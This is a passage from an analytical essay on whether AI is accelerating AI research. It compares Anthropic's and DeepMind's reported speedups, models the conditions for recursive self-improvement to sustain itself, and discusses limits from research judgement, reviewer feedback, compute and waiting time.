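Anthropic may have needed less extra labour than Cotra thinks if it also gave researchers more computers for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do so. A researcher who can program ten experiments a week instead of two gains little if the company's computers can still run only two.

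Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. If both inputs double, progress is twice as fast. Doubling labour alone would make it about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55), which is slightly less than half of the additional speed. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50% when we count the growth in experiment compute, compared with METR's 80%.

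METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this objection, because a company can give its researchers more computing power for experiments without using more to train its main models. But Tadepalli's argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, which don't show what it actually bought. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes the opposite, that labour has grown faster but computing power has not.

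Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more computers because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI caused the purchase but did not supply the computers. The distinction matters for recursive self-improvement because a better model can immediately supply more research labour, while more computers require money, chips and electricity.

### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

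In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. According to its documentation, the model has not reached either of the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated a roughly 30% chance that DeepMind would report crossing such a threshold by late 2027.

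The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

Cotra's arithmetic helps explain how AI can write most of a company's code without noticeably speeding up the company's progress. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The same work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 56%, of the original time, so the researcher is 1.8 times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour and their number hasn't increased, algorithmic progress is √1.8, or about 1.33, times as fast. If algorithms contributed half of overall progress before, overall progress is now only 17% faster. DeepMind could easily miss a change that small in a year or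 two of benchmark scores.

AI could also be a major factor in recent gains while the rate of progress stays the same. If improvements keep getting harder to find, a company needs more research effort every year to avoid slowing down. It might once have hired more people, and might now get much of that extra effort from AI. Its index would then show no acceleration, even though removing the AI would slow its progress considerably.

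The two companies may also really differ, either because Anthropic has better models for research or because its staff have handed over more of their work. Their indexes use different benchmarks, and neither company has published enough to put the two indexes on one scale. DeepMind's October report also describes measured trends, while Kavukcuoglu didn't say in the remark how much AI contributed.

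### When acceleration sustains itself

A company can double its rate of progress and then stay at the new speed, or even slow down again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026), another METR note, introduces a paper on whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Economists usually study this by holding computing power fixed and asking whether better AI adds research effort faster than further progress becomes harder.

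Cotra's model illustrates the condition. Suppose again that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes the next one take 1.5 times the effort. If labour and experiments are equally important, and the company adds no computers, effort grows as the square root of labour. Each doubling must therefore multiply research labour by more than 1.5², or 2.25, for the next doubling to take less time.

If each doubling multiplies labour by 4, effort doubles, and the next doubling takes 1.5/2, or 0.75, times as long. When the first takes 12 months, the later ones take 9, then 6.75, then about 5. An endless series of doublings would take no more than 48 months in total, so the process would have to run into some limit that the model leaves out. If each doubling only doubles labour, effort grows by 1.41 times and the first three doublings take 12, 12.7 and 13.5 months, so progress slows even though the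 company's own AI helps at every step.

In general, let a doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiply labour by 2^*s* and the difficulty of the next doubling by 2^*β*, and let *α* be the weight of labour in research (0.5 in Cotra's model). Progress speeds up when

*α* × *s* > *β*

This has the same form as Burtsev's reproduction number, with *αs*/*β* in place of χ*a*/σ. When *αs*/*β* is above 1, gains per month grow without any increase in staff or computers, so the ratio of successive gains (q) is also above 1.

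Davidson breaks the feedback down in a similar way and uses METR's findings to reassess each part. A modest rise in capability seems to have brought a large increase in useful labour, so *s* is probably much higher than Davidson had thought. *α* also looks somewhat higher. If labour alone has already doubled the pace of research, the supply of experiments can't have been as strict a limit as implied by some economists' view that research could go no faster than its slowest input. It could still become one later. If agents propose 50 experiments a week and the computers can run 100, doubling the number of proposals helps, but after that the company gains only by choosing better ones.

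The evidence on *β* is more ambiguous. Some recent progress came from new methods, such as reinforcement learning, that made improvements easier to find for a while, but these easy gains may run out. Davidson points out that something must have made progress faster, so people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should conclude that progress has been easier than they thought.

Davidson now expects AI to automate its own research sooner, but thinks it is still uncertain whether progress would then keep accelerating. Cotra is more worried, and argues that extrapolating the current trend, with acceleration compounding, implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation requires *αs* to stay above *β* through several more doublings, but METR has measured only one change of speed at one company. We would know much more if the time per doubling had shrunk several times in a row while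 experiment compute grew no faster than before.

Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without compounding. A one-off speedup of that size would fit the next ten years of progress into three to five, so full automation could be important even if q is below 1.

### Judgement and scored feedback

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had plenty of technical knowledge and didn't get tired, yet they made familiar human mistakes. They stopped too early, overrated weak results and defended a failing design instead of starting again. People learn to avoid these mistakes mainly through feedback on their choices, and that feedback comes slowly in research. It may take a researcher a year to find out whether a question was worth asking, whereas a programmer can test a program in seconds.

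Reviews by other researchers come sooner but are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. Kirgis and colleagues report that a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model trained to satisfy reviewers like these would learn many of their arbitrary preferences along with their good judgement.

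Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes that recent agents had written. The tests checked whether the code worked, but the maintainers would also have to keep working with it after merging it.

Asking experts to grade whole projects, as Kirgis and colleagues did, gives better feedback but is hard to scale. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of successful projects would take about 1,560 projects per version. If each took two days to grade, one expert would need about 14 years to grade a single version. The graders must also know the exact question well and must not have published their answer, because a model could have memorised it.

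This shortage of well-scored projects is a shortage of data, so a faster or larger model would not directly remove it. It may be less severe for AI than for people, since every copy of a model can benefit from feedback that one copy receives. A laboratory could also use the thousands of experiments it has already run to train a model to predict which ones worked. The model would learn about the kinds of experiment people have chosen to run, so the training might help less with unfamiliar questions.

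### Computers and waiting time

Computing power would still limit the agents even if they had excellent judgement, because an experiment needs the same amount whether a person or a machine designed it. Better judgement can reduce the number of experiments a project needs, and better algorithms can reduce the computing power each one uses, but the agents would still have to run the remaining experiments to get their results.

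Waiting time is harder to avoid than a shortage of computers. If a full-size training run takes three months and each one depends on the results of the last, a laboratory can complete only four in a year, even if its agents need only a minute to plan the next. It can test most ideas on smaller models in hours or days, and can run many of these tests at once. But Davidson notes that some algorithms may help only at a larger scale, so small experiments would miss them. How much the larger runs slow progress therefore depends on how well results from small models carry over to large ones.
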